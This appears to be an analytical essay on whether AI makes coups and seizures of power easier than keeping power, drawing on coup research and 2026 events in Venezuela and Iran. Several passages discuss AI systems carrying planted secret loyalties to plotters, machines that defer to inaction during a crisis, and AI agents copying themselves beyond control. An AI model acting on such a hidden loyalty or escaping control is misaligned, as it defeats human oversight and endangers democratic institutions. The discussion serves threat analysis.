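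Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most capable AI is at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. One reason is open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the trained parameters. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, plotters could not count on having better AI than their opponents for long, although the two were writing about keeping dangerous AI out of circulation, not about coups.

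They also offer a precedent from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that automatically test software for flaws, have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Before defences improved, however, teenagers could for a brief period knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. A tool that favours defenders in the long run could still help a coup, because a parliament that loses control of the army for one night may not get another chance, whereas a shop can restore its website the next morning.

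People with access to the same model can also have unequal power. A government or an AI company might run a million copies of a system when a newspaper can afford a hundred. Opponents may also depend on the people they are trying to restrain. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a president proposes to block the merger of two AI companies, and citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of the two companies' own models, so few citizens get independent advice, and the advisers argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

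The symmetry argument is weakest on physical force. With good AI, a judge could identify an illegal order within minutes and a journalist could publish it within the hour, but somebody would still have to stop the units carrying it out. If those units are machines that obey the president, better information would do very little to help the court stop them. The same tools would be far more useful before the machines were deployed, when they could help a legislator spot a dangerous procurement contract or an auditor find a secret loyalty.

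Foreign states are stronger than courts or newspapers because they have armies. They could keep a usurper weak abroad even if they couldn't remove him from power. The symmetry argument is weak inside an established autocracy, where independent judges and journalists are scarce and the government can decide who gets computing power. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI will help plotters in democracies than to doubt that it will help dictators stay in power.

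### Rulers misled by their own machines

Autocrats have trouble finding out what their subjects think, because people who could be imprisoned for complaining tend to keep quiet. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) argues that AI will tempt such rulers and then mislead them. According to the *Foreign Affairs* summary of the essay, machine learning seems to offer "an answer to their prayers", because it promises a way to learn whether people like a policy without asking them.

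The difficulty is in the data. In an invented example, people who know that the police read their messages praise the provincial governor. A ministry trains a model on those messages, and the model rates the province's people as content. The governor then raises the grain quota, people praise him more carefully, and the ministry trains the next version on that praise too. The leadership now has a precise but false measure of contentment, even though no official has lied.

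Farrell and colleagues think authoritarian countries are probably at least as prone to biased AI as democracies, and that their leaders won't see much of the bias. MediaPost quotes their conclusion that AI "can seriously undermine autocratic regimes" by reinforcing the regimes' own fantasies. They think machine learning harms democracies too, by spreading disinformation and worsening existing prejudices.

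In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe a related weakness. Developers who train a model to do well on average have to accept worse results in rare situations, and users may get no warning when one arises. Palace coups and revolutions are rare, and each tends to differ from the last. A dictator's software might therefore track everyday grievances well and still miss a plot to overthrow the regime.

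Dictators already live with bad information, however. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models how this happens without any AI. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely. AI would weaken him further only if it misled him more than his frightened subordinates do. It might instead inform him better, because it has no career to protect and could learn from harvest data or satellite images rather than praise, but only if officials let it report bad news.

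Serious mistakes also need not end a regime. Caplan noted this of the famines under Stalin and Mao, and the same paper gives Pol Pot's collectivisation as another example. *Spirals of Delusion* warns in its subtitle that AI makes dictators more dangerous, but more dangerous dictators may last just as long. The mistakes most likely to remove a ruler are fighting a war he cannot win and misjudging his own army. If AI led him to misjudge his army, disloyal officers would have an opening, so AI could make power both harder to keep and easier to seize in the same country.

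### Machines beyond punishment

Veitch's doubts about machine loyalty in *Algorithmic A-Legality* are part of a broader argument that autonomous AI is becoming "a-legal", meaning that the law cannot classify its conduct as either legal or illegal. An AI agent may be able to copy itself or move to computers in another country, and a regime can neither frighten it nor win it over.

A ruler may not need to do either if the machine follows every order, and he could retrain or switch off a machine he could not imprison. Veitch's argument therefore works only if the machines are unreliable or can escape control. AI systems do sometimes act outside their instructions, so the worry is reasonable, but Veitch supports it with legal theory rather than cases of regimes that AI has weakened.

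His economic argument does not depend on how machines behave. Governments that hold no free elections often justify their rule by delivering growth. Competing in AI ties them more closely to the booms and crashes of the world economy, so a crash could undermine their main claim to rule. Success could also leave a regime with many redundant and disaffected citizens, because the gains come partly from needing fewer workers.

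Whether those citizens could threaten a ruler depends on who polices them. Strikes and uprisings would probably fail once machines did the work and the fighting, as Hadshar argued. The risky period for a ruler would come earlier, when software had replaced office workers but human police, some with unemployed relatives, still had to control the crowds. A ruler who automated the police first, or shared enough of the new wealth, might survive this period. Displaced citizens therefore give more reason to expect trouble during the transition than to expect dictatorships to fail after it.

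### What would change a sceptic's mind

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers not to change their minds over one impressive or disappointing model, because their argument is about how AI is used. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, though they think obstacles outside the technology would remain. They are working on an early-warning system to show when AI agents have become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields. Even if it gave a warning, a sceptic could reasonably wait to see whether armies and ministries had changed.

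Some developments in established democracies should move sceptics towards the view that AI changes taking power more than keeping it. An army might deploy uncrewed armed units that a single office could command. In a series of trials, independent auditors might fail to find secret loyalties that developers had planted in AI systems. If the leading developer's advantage also grew from months to years, much of the symmetry argument would no longer hold.

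A sceptic would want evidence about how long rulers last before concluding that AI changes the keeping of power more than the taking of it. Researchers could compare autocracies that automated their policing early with similar ones that did so late, and count how many rulers in each group lost power to insiders or revolts. The comparison would take years, and it could mislead because rulers who are already rich and secure can afford more technology. It would still test the claims of Farrell and colleagues and of Veitch, which both imply that heavy reliance on AI will eventually make a regime less secure. A quicker test would be whether officials in such a regime act on bad news from their software or adjust the software until it reports better news.

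## How much human cooperation a seizure needs

All three views depend on how much help a plotter needs. If a coup needs the consent of most of an army, AI would have to replace most of an army before it made coups much easier, but it would have to replace far less if a coup needs only a few hundred soldiers while everyone else stays at home. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how coups succeed and fail, using a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

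### Why soldiers follow the likely winner

Singh rejects two older accounts of coups, one that treats a coup as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, and another that treats it as an election in which officers support whichever side they agree with. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a review of Singh's book, the historian Danny Orbach reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They joined the side that seemed more likely to win, partly out of self-interest and partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers.

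Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Such a game can have two stable outcomes. Officers may defend a government or accept a junta that they all dislike, because each expects the others to do the same.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. An army has three equal units, and a side wins if at least two units back it. Each unit scores 10 points if it backs the winning side. It also scores 2 points for backing the government, whether or not the government wins, because all three units prefer the government.

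| What the other two units do | Score for backing the government | Score for backing the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| Both back the government | 12 | 0 |
| They back different sides | 12 | 10 |
| Both back the plotters | 2 | 10 |

If all three units back the government, none of them gains by switching alone. The same is true if all three back the plotters, even though every unit would have preferred that they all back the government. So the result depends on what each unit expects the others to do. If a unit thinks that each of the others has the same independent chance of joining the plotters, it does better to join them when that chance is above 60%. If one unit has already joined openly, the second does better to follow if it thinks the chance that the third will join is above 20%.

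Plotters can therefore win without being popular, as long as they look certain to succeed. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. Plotters rush to the radio station because a broadcast gives every officer the news and lets each one know that the others have heard it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws here on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows.

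On AXRP, Davidson described another of the book's examples. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone in the room has agreed to a coup. Some have agreed and others have been vague. Nobody wants to be the first to object, so each commander takes the others' silence as agreement.

Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, which he explains by the generals' greater influence over what other people believe. But generals also command more troops, so we would expect the same pattern if fighting decided coups.

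The example also suggests why coups are rare in mature democracies. If the units cared enough about the law to score 11 points for backing the government, rather than 2, no unit would gain by joining the plotters, whatever it expected the others to do. The plotters therefore could not bluff them into a coup with a confident radio announcement.

### Few must act, but many must not resist

Even soldiers who would never join a coup may fail to stop one, because they can stay in their barracks. Suppose an army has three units of equal size, and one starts a coup. The two loyal units could defeat it together, but either would lose alone. If each expects the other to stay put, neither moves, and the plotters win with a third of the army.

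On AXRP, Filan said he would expect two-thirds of an army to beat one-third. Davidson agreed that it would if the two-thirds all knew they were on the same side. But they may not know, and meeting to find out is dangerous, because anyone who speaks up may be opposing the new rulers. A seizure therefore needs active support from a few people and non-resistance from many.

Davidson and colleagues cite three coups by very small forces from Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020): 150 soldiers in Gabon in 1963, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. They suggest that other units might not intervene for reasons including fear of bloodshed, threats to key officers, confusion that lasts until it is too late, and inertia.

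The Gabon example has the wrong year, and the coup did not last. *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964), a news report from the following week, dates President Léon M'ba's overthrow to 17 February 1964. French troops began flying in the next day, and M'ba was president again by 20 February. According to Time's *Gabon, West Germany*, the rebels had not blocked the airport runway. The coup failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. The plotters had needed very few people to overcome the Gabonese state, but they also needed France not to intervene.

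These forces were also larger relative to their armies than they sound. The encyclopedia article *1964 Gabonese coup d'état* puts Gabon's army at 600 men, so 150 soldiers were a quarter of it. It puts Dahomey's army at 800 men in 1963, and if the army was still about that size in 1967, the 60 soldiers were about one in thirteen. Ghana's 1966 coup is better evidence that a small minority can win, because 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 toppled Kwame Nkrumah.

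### How often coups happen and succeed

Examples of tiny forces that won can make coups look easier than they are. In October 2024, Powell and Thyne's list contained 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245, almost exactly half, had succeeded. That is about one attempt for every 25 years that a country existed. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to the data for the following weeks.

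The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois uses a broader definition and records many more events. From 1945 to early 2026 it counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a similar success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 41%, though no list can include plots that nobody discovered.

The success rate is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to organise a coup. Plotters who cannot find a few willing officers usually give up or get caught before they start, so most of the attempts on these lists come from people who thought they had enough help. If AI could supply that help, it might greatly raise the number of attempts without changing the share that succeed.

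It is also unclear whether plotters have become better or worse at carrying out coups. Pew Research Center reported in 2017 that a quarter of the decade's 24 coup attempts had succeeded, compared with well over half between 1946 and 1969. A year earlier, Quartz ran the headline *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful*. With so few attempts in a decade, a handful of cases or a different definition of a coup can change the trend.

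The pattern across countries is much clearer. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, Singh found that about half of the world's countries had experienced military coups. Some have had far more than others, and Bolivia alone accounts for 23 of the attempts on Powell and Thyne's list. Europe had only 2.6% of the attempts between 1950 and 2010. In an interview republished by Transcend Media Service, Powell said that coups mostly happen in poor and unstable countries, and that one coup often leads to more. He also saw a growing share in new democracies, especially those already sliding towards authoritarian rule.

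There are too few cases among mature democracies to estimate a reliable rate of successful coups. Suppose 25 countries had each been mature democracies for 40 years without one. That record would still be compatible with a chance of about 0.3% per country per year, or 3% over a decade. We can infer from the history that the risk has been low, but not whether it was one in thirty or one in a thousand per decade.

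### Moscow, Turkey and Seoul

Three failed attempts show what happens when plotters have plenty of armed force but lack either active support or non-resistance.

In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against Gorbachev had much more power than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. In Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side used misinformation to convince the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt their own troops and called off their attack on parliament at the last moment, almost certain that the soldiers would not obey. The coup collapsed soon after.

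In Turkey in July 2016, coup plotters acted in line with Singh's theory when they occupied a major television station and announced their victory. But they had failed to kill President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that one broadcast can no longer decide a coup's outcome in a country with many television channels and social media. He also thinks the case casts doubt on Singh's finding that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup. In Benin, soldiers also declared on state television on 7 December 2025 that they had seized control, but the government was fully back in charge a day later, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*.

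In South Korea's attempted executive coup, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024, and elite army units moved to occupy key institutions. Legislators hurried to the National Assembly while crowds gathered to confront the troops. Special forces tried to prevent a vote, but at 1:02 am 190 legislators voted unanimously to lift martial law, according to the encyclopedia article *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*. Yoon accepted the vote at about 4:30 am.

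The soldiers' reluctance mattered as much as the vote. OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) reports that the military balked at using force. The political scientist Kang Won-taek attributes this partly to memories of May 1980, when the military government crushed an uprising in Gwangju. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) adds that parts of the military supported Yoon while others undermined him. It also argues that legislatures may now play a larger role in such contests, which used to depend mainly on whether the armed forces were united.

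The Moscow plotters lost faith in their active supporters, while the Turkish plotters had soldiers on the streets but met open resistance from civilians and politicians. Yoon faced both problems, as his troops held back and legislators turned out to oppose him.

Many people had considered South Korea a stable democracy. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* notes that the country had had four peaceful changes of government and no coup attempts since 1987. Its institutions did not deter Yoon from trying, though they probably helped to stop him. Yoon was also unpopular and faced a strong opposition, so a more popular president might have done better with the same soldiers. Researchers writing in Asia Times counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including Yoon's. Goldsmith's total and Baturo and Tolstrup's are higher, partly because they include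 leaders who were not democratically elected.

### Where the coordination theory falls short

Soldiers who hesitate because they remember a massacre are considering more than who will win. Orbach makes a similar point about Japan in February 1936, when junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several political and military leaders. On the first day, the senior generals seemed divided, and some undecided officers considered joining the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard himself if the generals did not act. Even officers who sympathised with the rebels could not defy a ruler they regarded as divine.

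Orbach accepts Singh's theory in general but thinks it neglects ideology and civilian elites. He notes that the data begin in 1950, which excludes the European, Chinese and Japanese coups of the interwar years, and that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Even the Ghanaian evidence does not always fit the theory. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* discusses a failed coup there in 1967, in which the plotters controlled the broadcasts and discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

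We can fit these cases into the three-unit example by changing how much soldiers value loyalty. But this makes the theory less useful for prediction, because we can rarely measure that loyalty before a crisis. It also means Singh's results from countries with frequent coups may not carry over to the United States, where a plotter would have to overcome both the soldiers' own loyalty and their expectation that everyone else is loyal.

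### What an automated army would change

Machines' behaviour in a crisis would depend on their training and instructions, not on a guess about who was going to win. This could help plotters even if most of the army were still human. Suppose one of the three units consists of robots that obey the plotters, and everybody knows it. If the two human units value loyalty at 2 points, each needs to see only a 20% chance that the other will join, instead of 60%. If they value it at 11 points, they still won't join, but each may be more reluctant to fight machines that will not give up.

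If the plotters could be sure the robots would obey, they would also avoid the doubts that ruined the Moscow coup. Davidson and colleagues think armies are unlikely to buy systems trained specifically to take part in coups. The plotters would more likely be relying on generally obedient robots to follow an illegal order too. If they could reliably test this beforehand, the attempt would be much less risky.

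In a fully automated army, plotters might need to control only a small share of the machines. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of the systems being secretly loyal to the plotter could be enough if the other 90% "defer to inaction" during a chaotic constitutional crisis. Designers might choose inaction as a precaution, to keep the machines from shooting the wrong people. But it would also give plotters the lack of resistance they now have to get by bluffing. Davidson and colleagues add that a head of state who could not take control of the military's machines might still be able to stop them from intervening.

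Designers could instead instruct the machines to defend the legislature against anyone who attacked it. A false broadcast about who was winning would then have no effect on them, and a coup could become harder than it is against human soldiers. But the machines would have to recognise a coup. Yoon presented his orders as a lawful use of emergency powers, and plotters could try to trick the machines into attacking a legitimate government by telling them it was staging a coup.

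Even if the plotters controlled the whole army, they would still need police, officials and the public to acquiesce. Civilians would probably have less power to stop them than civilians had in Turkey or South Korea. Singh found that civilians hardly matter during a coup unless they can strongly influence officers. A crowd can similarly influence an ordinary soldier, stopping a tank if the driver is unwilling to run people over. Crowds would have much less power against robots that would fire on them, although a massacre could turn wavering officials against the plotters.

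Police and officials are harder to bypass, but at first plotters need most of them only to keep doing their jobs and avoid open defiance. Davidson thinks people have little reason to oppose a new regime once they believe that all the armed forces support it, so a plotter who has won over the army has usually won over the ministries too. This is plausible where officials have lived through several coups. In an established democracy, however, many officials would expect their colleagues to refuse, and judges or regional leaders could refuse publicly, signalling others to do the same. Foreign governments can send signals too, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns that if the United States formally declares too early that a coup has taken place, it can turn a shaky attempt into an accomplished fact.

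Automating the army would therefore remove the need for willing soldiers long before it removed the need for everyone else to go along. That may be enough to seize power, because people who disapprove need time to find out that others will join them. In Seoul, the legislators had about two and a half hours between the declaration of martial law and their vote.

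## Whether speed and the removal of leaders could replace that cooperation

Suppose President Yoon's troops had sealed South Korea's National Assembly ten minutes after he declared martial law. The legislators would have opposed him just as strongly, but they could not have met to vote, and the soldiers who were holding back would have had no vote to justify their restraint. A fast enough seizure could succeed without persuading anybody, because it would be over before its opponents could organize. Before armies have robots, AI could change a seizure mainly by making it faster.

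### How speed changes what people expect

If soldiers follow the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, a government's defenders have to show quickly that they might win. A president who is still free to speak can do this, and so can a general who publicly refuses an order, but these signals take time to produce and spread. If loyal commanders needed three hours to discover that most of the army was on their side, for example, a six-hour coup would face a united army halfway through, but a two-hour coup would be over before the army united.

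Speed helps plotters most when it lets them overtake the defenders. Cutting their time from two hours to one would gain them very little if they were already faster, and cutting it from six hours to four would not help much if they were still slower. They can also overtake the defenders by slowing them down, for instance by capturing the leaders who would give the signal or disrupting the networks that would carry it. But a total blackout would also block the plotters' own messages. They need officers and officials to hear that they have won, and a blackout could leave both groups waiting for news.

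*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a general version of the defenders' problem, in which technology speeds up while people and institutions do not. In its example, the Cuban missile crisis happens ten times faster, so it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision. A parliament faces the same difficulty in a coup, because its members still have to travel, reach a quorum and vote, no matter how fast the plotters' computers are.

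Defenders can save time by deciding some things in advance. A legislature could adopt rules for meeting remotely, or settle whose orders the army should follow if the president disappears. Even a quick victory may only postpone the opposition, as in Gabon, where French troops soon restored the president.

### What AI could shorten

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 gives the best public evidence of how much AI can speed up military planning. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the Pentagon. Maven combines radar signals, drone images and electronic communications into one picture, then suggests targets and the units best placed to strike them. A Pentagon official said that commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems for this. He was speaking at Palantir's own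 conference, but the scale of the campaign makes the claim believable. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

A plotter could use similar software to find leaders or coordinate many actions with a much smaller planning staff, which would leave fewer people who could betray the plot. But the software would not make anyone travel faster. The Israeli jets that opened the war took off from bases two hours away, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), and the United States had already moved a large force into position.

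Acting everywhere at once can even increase the number of people a plot needs. Suppose plotters must take control of eight places, and one team needs an hour for each. A single team would take at least eight hours, which gives opponents time to organise. Eight teams could finish in an hour, but the plotters would have to recruit eight times as many people, any of whom might refuse or report the plot. AI could coordinate the eight teams, but without robots it could not replace them, so the plotters would still have to give up some secrecy to act faster.

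Somebody also has to check that the information is right. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that a preliminary US military assessment blamed maps that still showed the building as part of a military base. According to that assessment, the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was the likelier cause, and it is unclear whether AI contributed. Still, people who must approve targets faster have less time to notice an outdated map. A similar mistake during a coup could give the plotters' opponents a reason to rally.

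Public acceptance is even harder to speed up. Plotters might control the capital by morning, but judges, regional leaders and foreign governments would spend days deciding whether to treat them as the government.

### Whether hacking could shrink the conspiracy

Some parts of a seizure of power may not require anyone to be physically present. If an AI system can find and exploit software flaws by itself, a few people could disrupt networks that only a team of specialists could have attacked before. Better hacking could therefore allow a smaller group to attempt a coup, even if everyone else in the country would still oppose it.

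*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that cyber-attacks, unlike other kinds of warfare, can give the attacker control of a country's forces as well as disable them. Until there are automated forces to capture, though, hacking mainly gives plotters time and causes confusion. That could be decisive when two people already have plausible claims to the same office. It would help much less if the plotters had no claim, because officials would have little reason to obey them once the networks came back.

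A developer could let the operators of important networks use a new model before anyone else, so that they can find the flaws first. But the developer would then be deciding which institutions to protect, and that is a lot of influence for a private company whose own leaders might be the plotters.

### What happens when a leader is killed

Speed is most useful to plotters if removing a few people leaves a government unable to respond. Good evidence exists on what happens after one leader dies. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2007) searched newspaper archives for assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They found 298 attempts. The attackers used their weapon in 251 of these and killed the leader in 59.

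Jones and Olken compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones. Comparing countries with and without assassinations would have been misleading, because attempts are more common during wars and other crises, which can themselves change a government. They assumed that chance mostly decides whether an attack succeeds once someone has fired the gun or set off the bomb. Hitler escaped a bomb in 1939 because bad weather stopped him from flying, so he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before it exploded. Idi Amin survived in 1976 because a grenade bounced off his chest. Before the attacks, the two groups of countries looked similar on seven of the eight measures that Jones and Olken checked, all except population.

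After an assassination attempt, an autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year if its leader was killed than if he survived. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the rules if he was killed. The killing of a democratic leader made no detectable difference to a country's institutions.

But about three-quarters of the attacks failed, and Jones and Olken estimate, more tentatively, that failure made democracy slightly less likely. Averaged over successes and failures, an attack on an autocrat raised the chance of democracy by only about three points. If AI made such attacks succeed 90% of the time, the same estimates would imply a rise of about 12 points, which is still too small to turn most autocracies into democracies. Rulers would also probably respond by hiding or sharing their authority, so the old estimates might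 no longer apply.

Jones and Olken left out killings by people trying to seize power for themselves, so we can learn little about coups from these results, and nothing about how often a plotter who kills the ruler goes on to rule. The finding about democracies suggests that their institutions can cope with the death of one leader when no armed group is ready to take over. A plot that removed the president, the lawful successors and the heads of the legislature together would be a much harder test.

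The evidence on armed groups is less clear. *The Economics of Assassination*, a 2008 blog post from the Center for a New American Security, argues that whether targeted killings work depends on the dynamics of the group. *শীর্ষ নেতারা নিহত হওয়ার পরও যেভাবে টিকে থাকে ইরান*, a column in the Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo about how Iran outlasts its leaders, gives the example of Qasem Soleimani, who ran Iran's network of allied militias. After a US drone killed him in January 2020, many analysts expected the network to collapse, but Iran quickly appointed a successor, who kept it going with looser control.

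One case cannot establish a pattern, and Soleimani's network had a state behind it. A government should usually be easier to hold together than a band of fighters who follow one commander, because it has salaried officials and written rules about who takes over. But its leaders may be easier to find, because they work in known buildings and hold scheduled meetings.

### Venezuela after Maduro

On 3 January 2026, more than 150 US aircraft entered Venezuela, bombed targets in and around Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro, according to Washington Hispanic's *Figuras chavistas levantan la voz contra el 'delcysmo'*. Venezuela's defence ministry put the number of people killed at 83, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Maduro was taken to New York to face drug-trafficking charges.

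Méndez and Babu wrote for Reuters in February that, according to The Wall Street Journal, US forces had used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Reuters could not verify this, but two sources told Axios the same thing. Claude's role is unclear and could have been anything from summarising documents to something much closer to the fighting. The reports are therefore weak evidence that AI made the capture possible, and the raid still required a large force.

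Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's former vice-president and long-standing ally, became acting president. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported in early July that her 180-day mandate was about to run out and that nobody knew what would follow. She was still in office at the end of October, when she promised elections without giving a date, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). The US State Department has indicated that she should vacate the presidency in 2027.

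The movement that Hugo Chávez founded still controls parliament, which Rodríguez's brother leads. But Rodríguez has replaced Maduro's associates in the cabinet with people closer to her. La Opinión's *Cómo se va difuminando la figura de Maduro en la nueva Venezuela* (2026) cites a journalist's count that she named Maduro in her speeches 86 times in January and 8 times in April. Her government has also opened the oil industry to foreign investors. The White House says an agreement with her gives the United States majority control of more than 65 billion barrels, about a fifth of the country's reserves.

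So the ruling movement survived, but it lost its leader and much of its programme. Elías Jaua, vice-president under Chávez, told the news agency EFE that the new relationship was imposed after military aggression. If he is right, the United States got its way more by remaining able to attack Maduro's successor than by removing Maduro. Domestic plotters would need a similar hold over whoever replaced the ruler they removed.

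### Iran after Khamenei

Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, in the first strikes of the war. By the end of March, the Israeli military claimed to have killed more than 250 other senior officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a classified AI platform that searched data from hacked street cameras, payment systems and internet hubs for clues to leaders' locations. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that without AI the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible, to do in that way".

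The Philadelphia Inquirer's account comes from anonymous Israeli officials, who had reason to praise their own methods, but even they did not give AI all the credit. Israel had informants inside the regime and had followed the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of a year. It brought the attack forward when it learned that a meeting had moved from the evening to the morning. The officials were amazed that Khamenei's circle had met above ground in central Tehran when war was obviously close. On the US side, Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude was one part of the larger Maven system. AI probably made the leaders easier to find, but nobody outside these services can say how much.

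Iran's own controls made its leaders easier to watch. The government had routed communications through central hubs so that it could cut citizens off during unrest, and Israel broke into those hubs. A system built to monitor or silence a whole population may therefore also help a foreign enemy find the ruler who built it.

In early March, Israel bombed the headquarters of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. The members survived because they were meeting online. On 8 March they chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. Mojtaba was badly injured in the first strike and has not appeared in public since, though written messages in his name continued until at least 26 November.

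In practice, six men make Iran's main decisions together, and four of them are current or former military commanders, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* says their security council's decisions still formally require the supreme leader's approval. The constitution allows a temporary council to replace a leader who cannot do the job, but Iran has not announced one.

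The regime's control of the streets also survived. Hindustan Times reports that Hossein Taeb, head of the large Basij paramilitary force, has organised nightly rallies to occupy the squares where protesters might gather. He has also distributed rifles to loyalists and overseen nearly 700 executions this year. Commanders have the authority to keep firing missiles if their superiors die. Delegating authority in this way makes a state harder to disable by killing its leaders, but it also lets more officers use force on their own, which could help someone planning a coup.

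Other governments may still cope less well than Iran's with losing their leaders. The regime had killed thousands of protesters in January, and many Iranians might have welcomed its fall, but the foreign attack strengthened patriotic feeling. Plotters who removed the leadership from inside the country might not provoke the same reaction. The regime also had years of experience in suppressing unrest, which a new government would lack.

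### Removing a ruler without ruling

Neither attacker governed the country it attacked. The United States bargains with Maduro's former allies, and the generals who replaced Khamenei have been more willing than he was to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Both cases fit the view that AI changes keeping power more than taking it. Better targeting helped the attackers remove leaders, but it did not give them anyone to collect taxes or police the streets.

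Those who think AI matters more for seizing power than for keeping it can reply that foreign air strikes are a poor model of a coup, because domestic plotters would have people ready to take over. They can also point out that AI was already helping armies to find and remove leaders in 2026, whereas no ruler has yet replaced the police with machines. A sceptic would answer that both operations needed the armed forces of powerful states, so they are weak evidence of what a small group could do with the same software.

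### Plotters who already command the state

The best objection to the lesson from Venezuela and Iran is that some plotters already have a state to rule with, so removing leaders could be nearly all they need to do. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A president already has ministries that take orders, and needs only to stop the legislature, the courts or a rival from interfering. An army chief may need to remove only the president and a few possible successors.

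When Rodríguez took over in Venezuela, her own movement already ran the ministries and parliament, so she did not have to win them over one by one. She had not staged a coup, but an insider who did could start with similar advantages. The head of an AI company would lack those advantages and would still face the problem of governing after seizing power.

The insider's advantage is smaller in an established democracy, where some officials would stop obeying a president who arrested legislators. Removing opponents also achieves less in a federal country with independent courts and elected regional governments, because many other people can take their place.

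Sometimes, though, a leader needs to stop only a few people. South Korea's National Assembly has 300 seats, and lifting martial law takes a majority. Yoon could have blocked the vote by keeping out 40 of the 190 legislators who reached the chamber. Better information about where they were might have helped, but he would still have needed soldiers willing to stop them.

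## How long rulers installed by coups last and why they fall

If President Yoon had kept enough legislators out of the chamber, he would still have had to hold on to office. To judge how much AI might help such a ruler, we need to know how long these rulers last without it and what usually removes them. Political scientists have detailed records of both, though mostly from countries much poorer than those that lead in AI.

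### Leaders, regimes and spells of autocracy

A leader's tenure ends when that person leaves office. A regime ends when a different group takes over, with its own rules about who can lead the country. An autocratic spell, the unbroken time a country goes without democracy, ends only when democracy returns.

A long period of military rule can include several regimes. Military men governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, and Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, count three regimes in those years. General René Barrientos ruled with a faction of the army and civilian allies until he died in 1969. Senior officers then formed a junta, and in 1971 Colonel Hugo Banzer took personal control.

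The data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before they were ousted, half the average for regimes. The median autocratic spell lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on the measure of democracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy, because the regime often survived, and when it did not, another autocracy usually replaced it. A technology that kept a general in office for life might therefore not delay democracy if another dictator would have followed him anyway.

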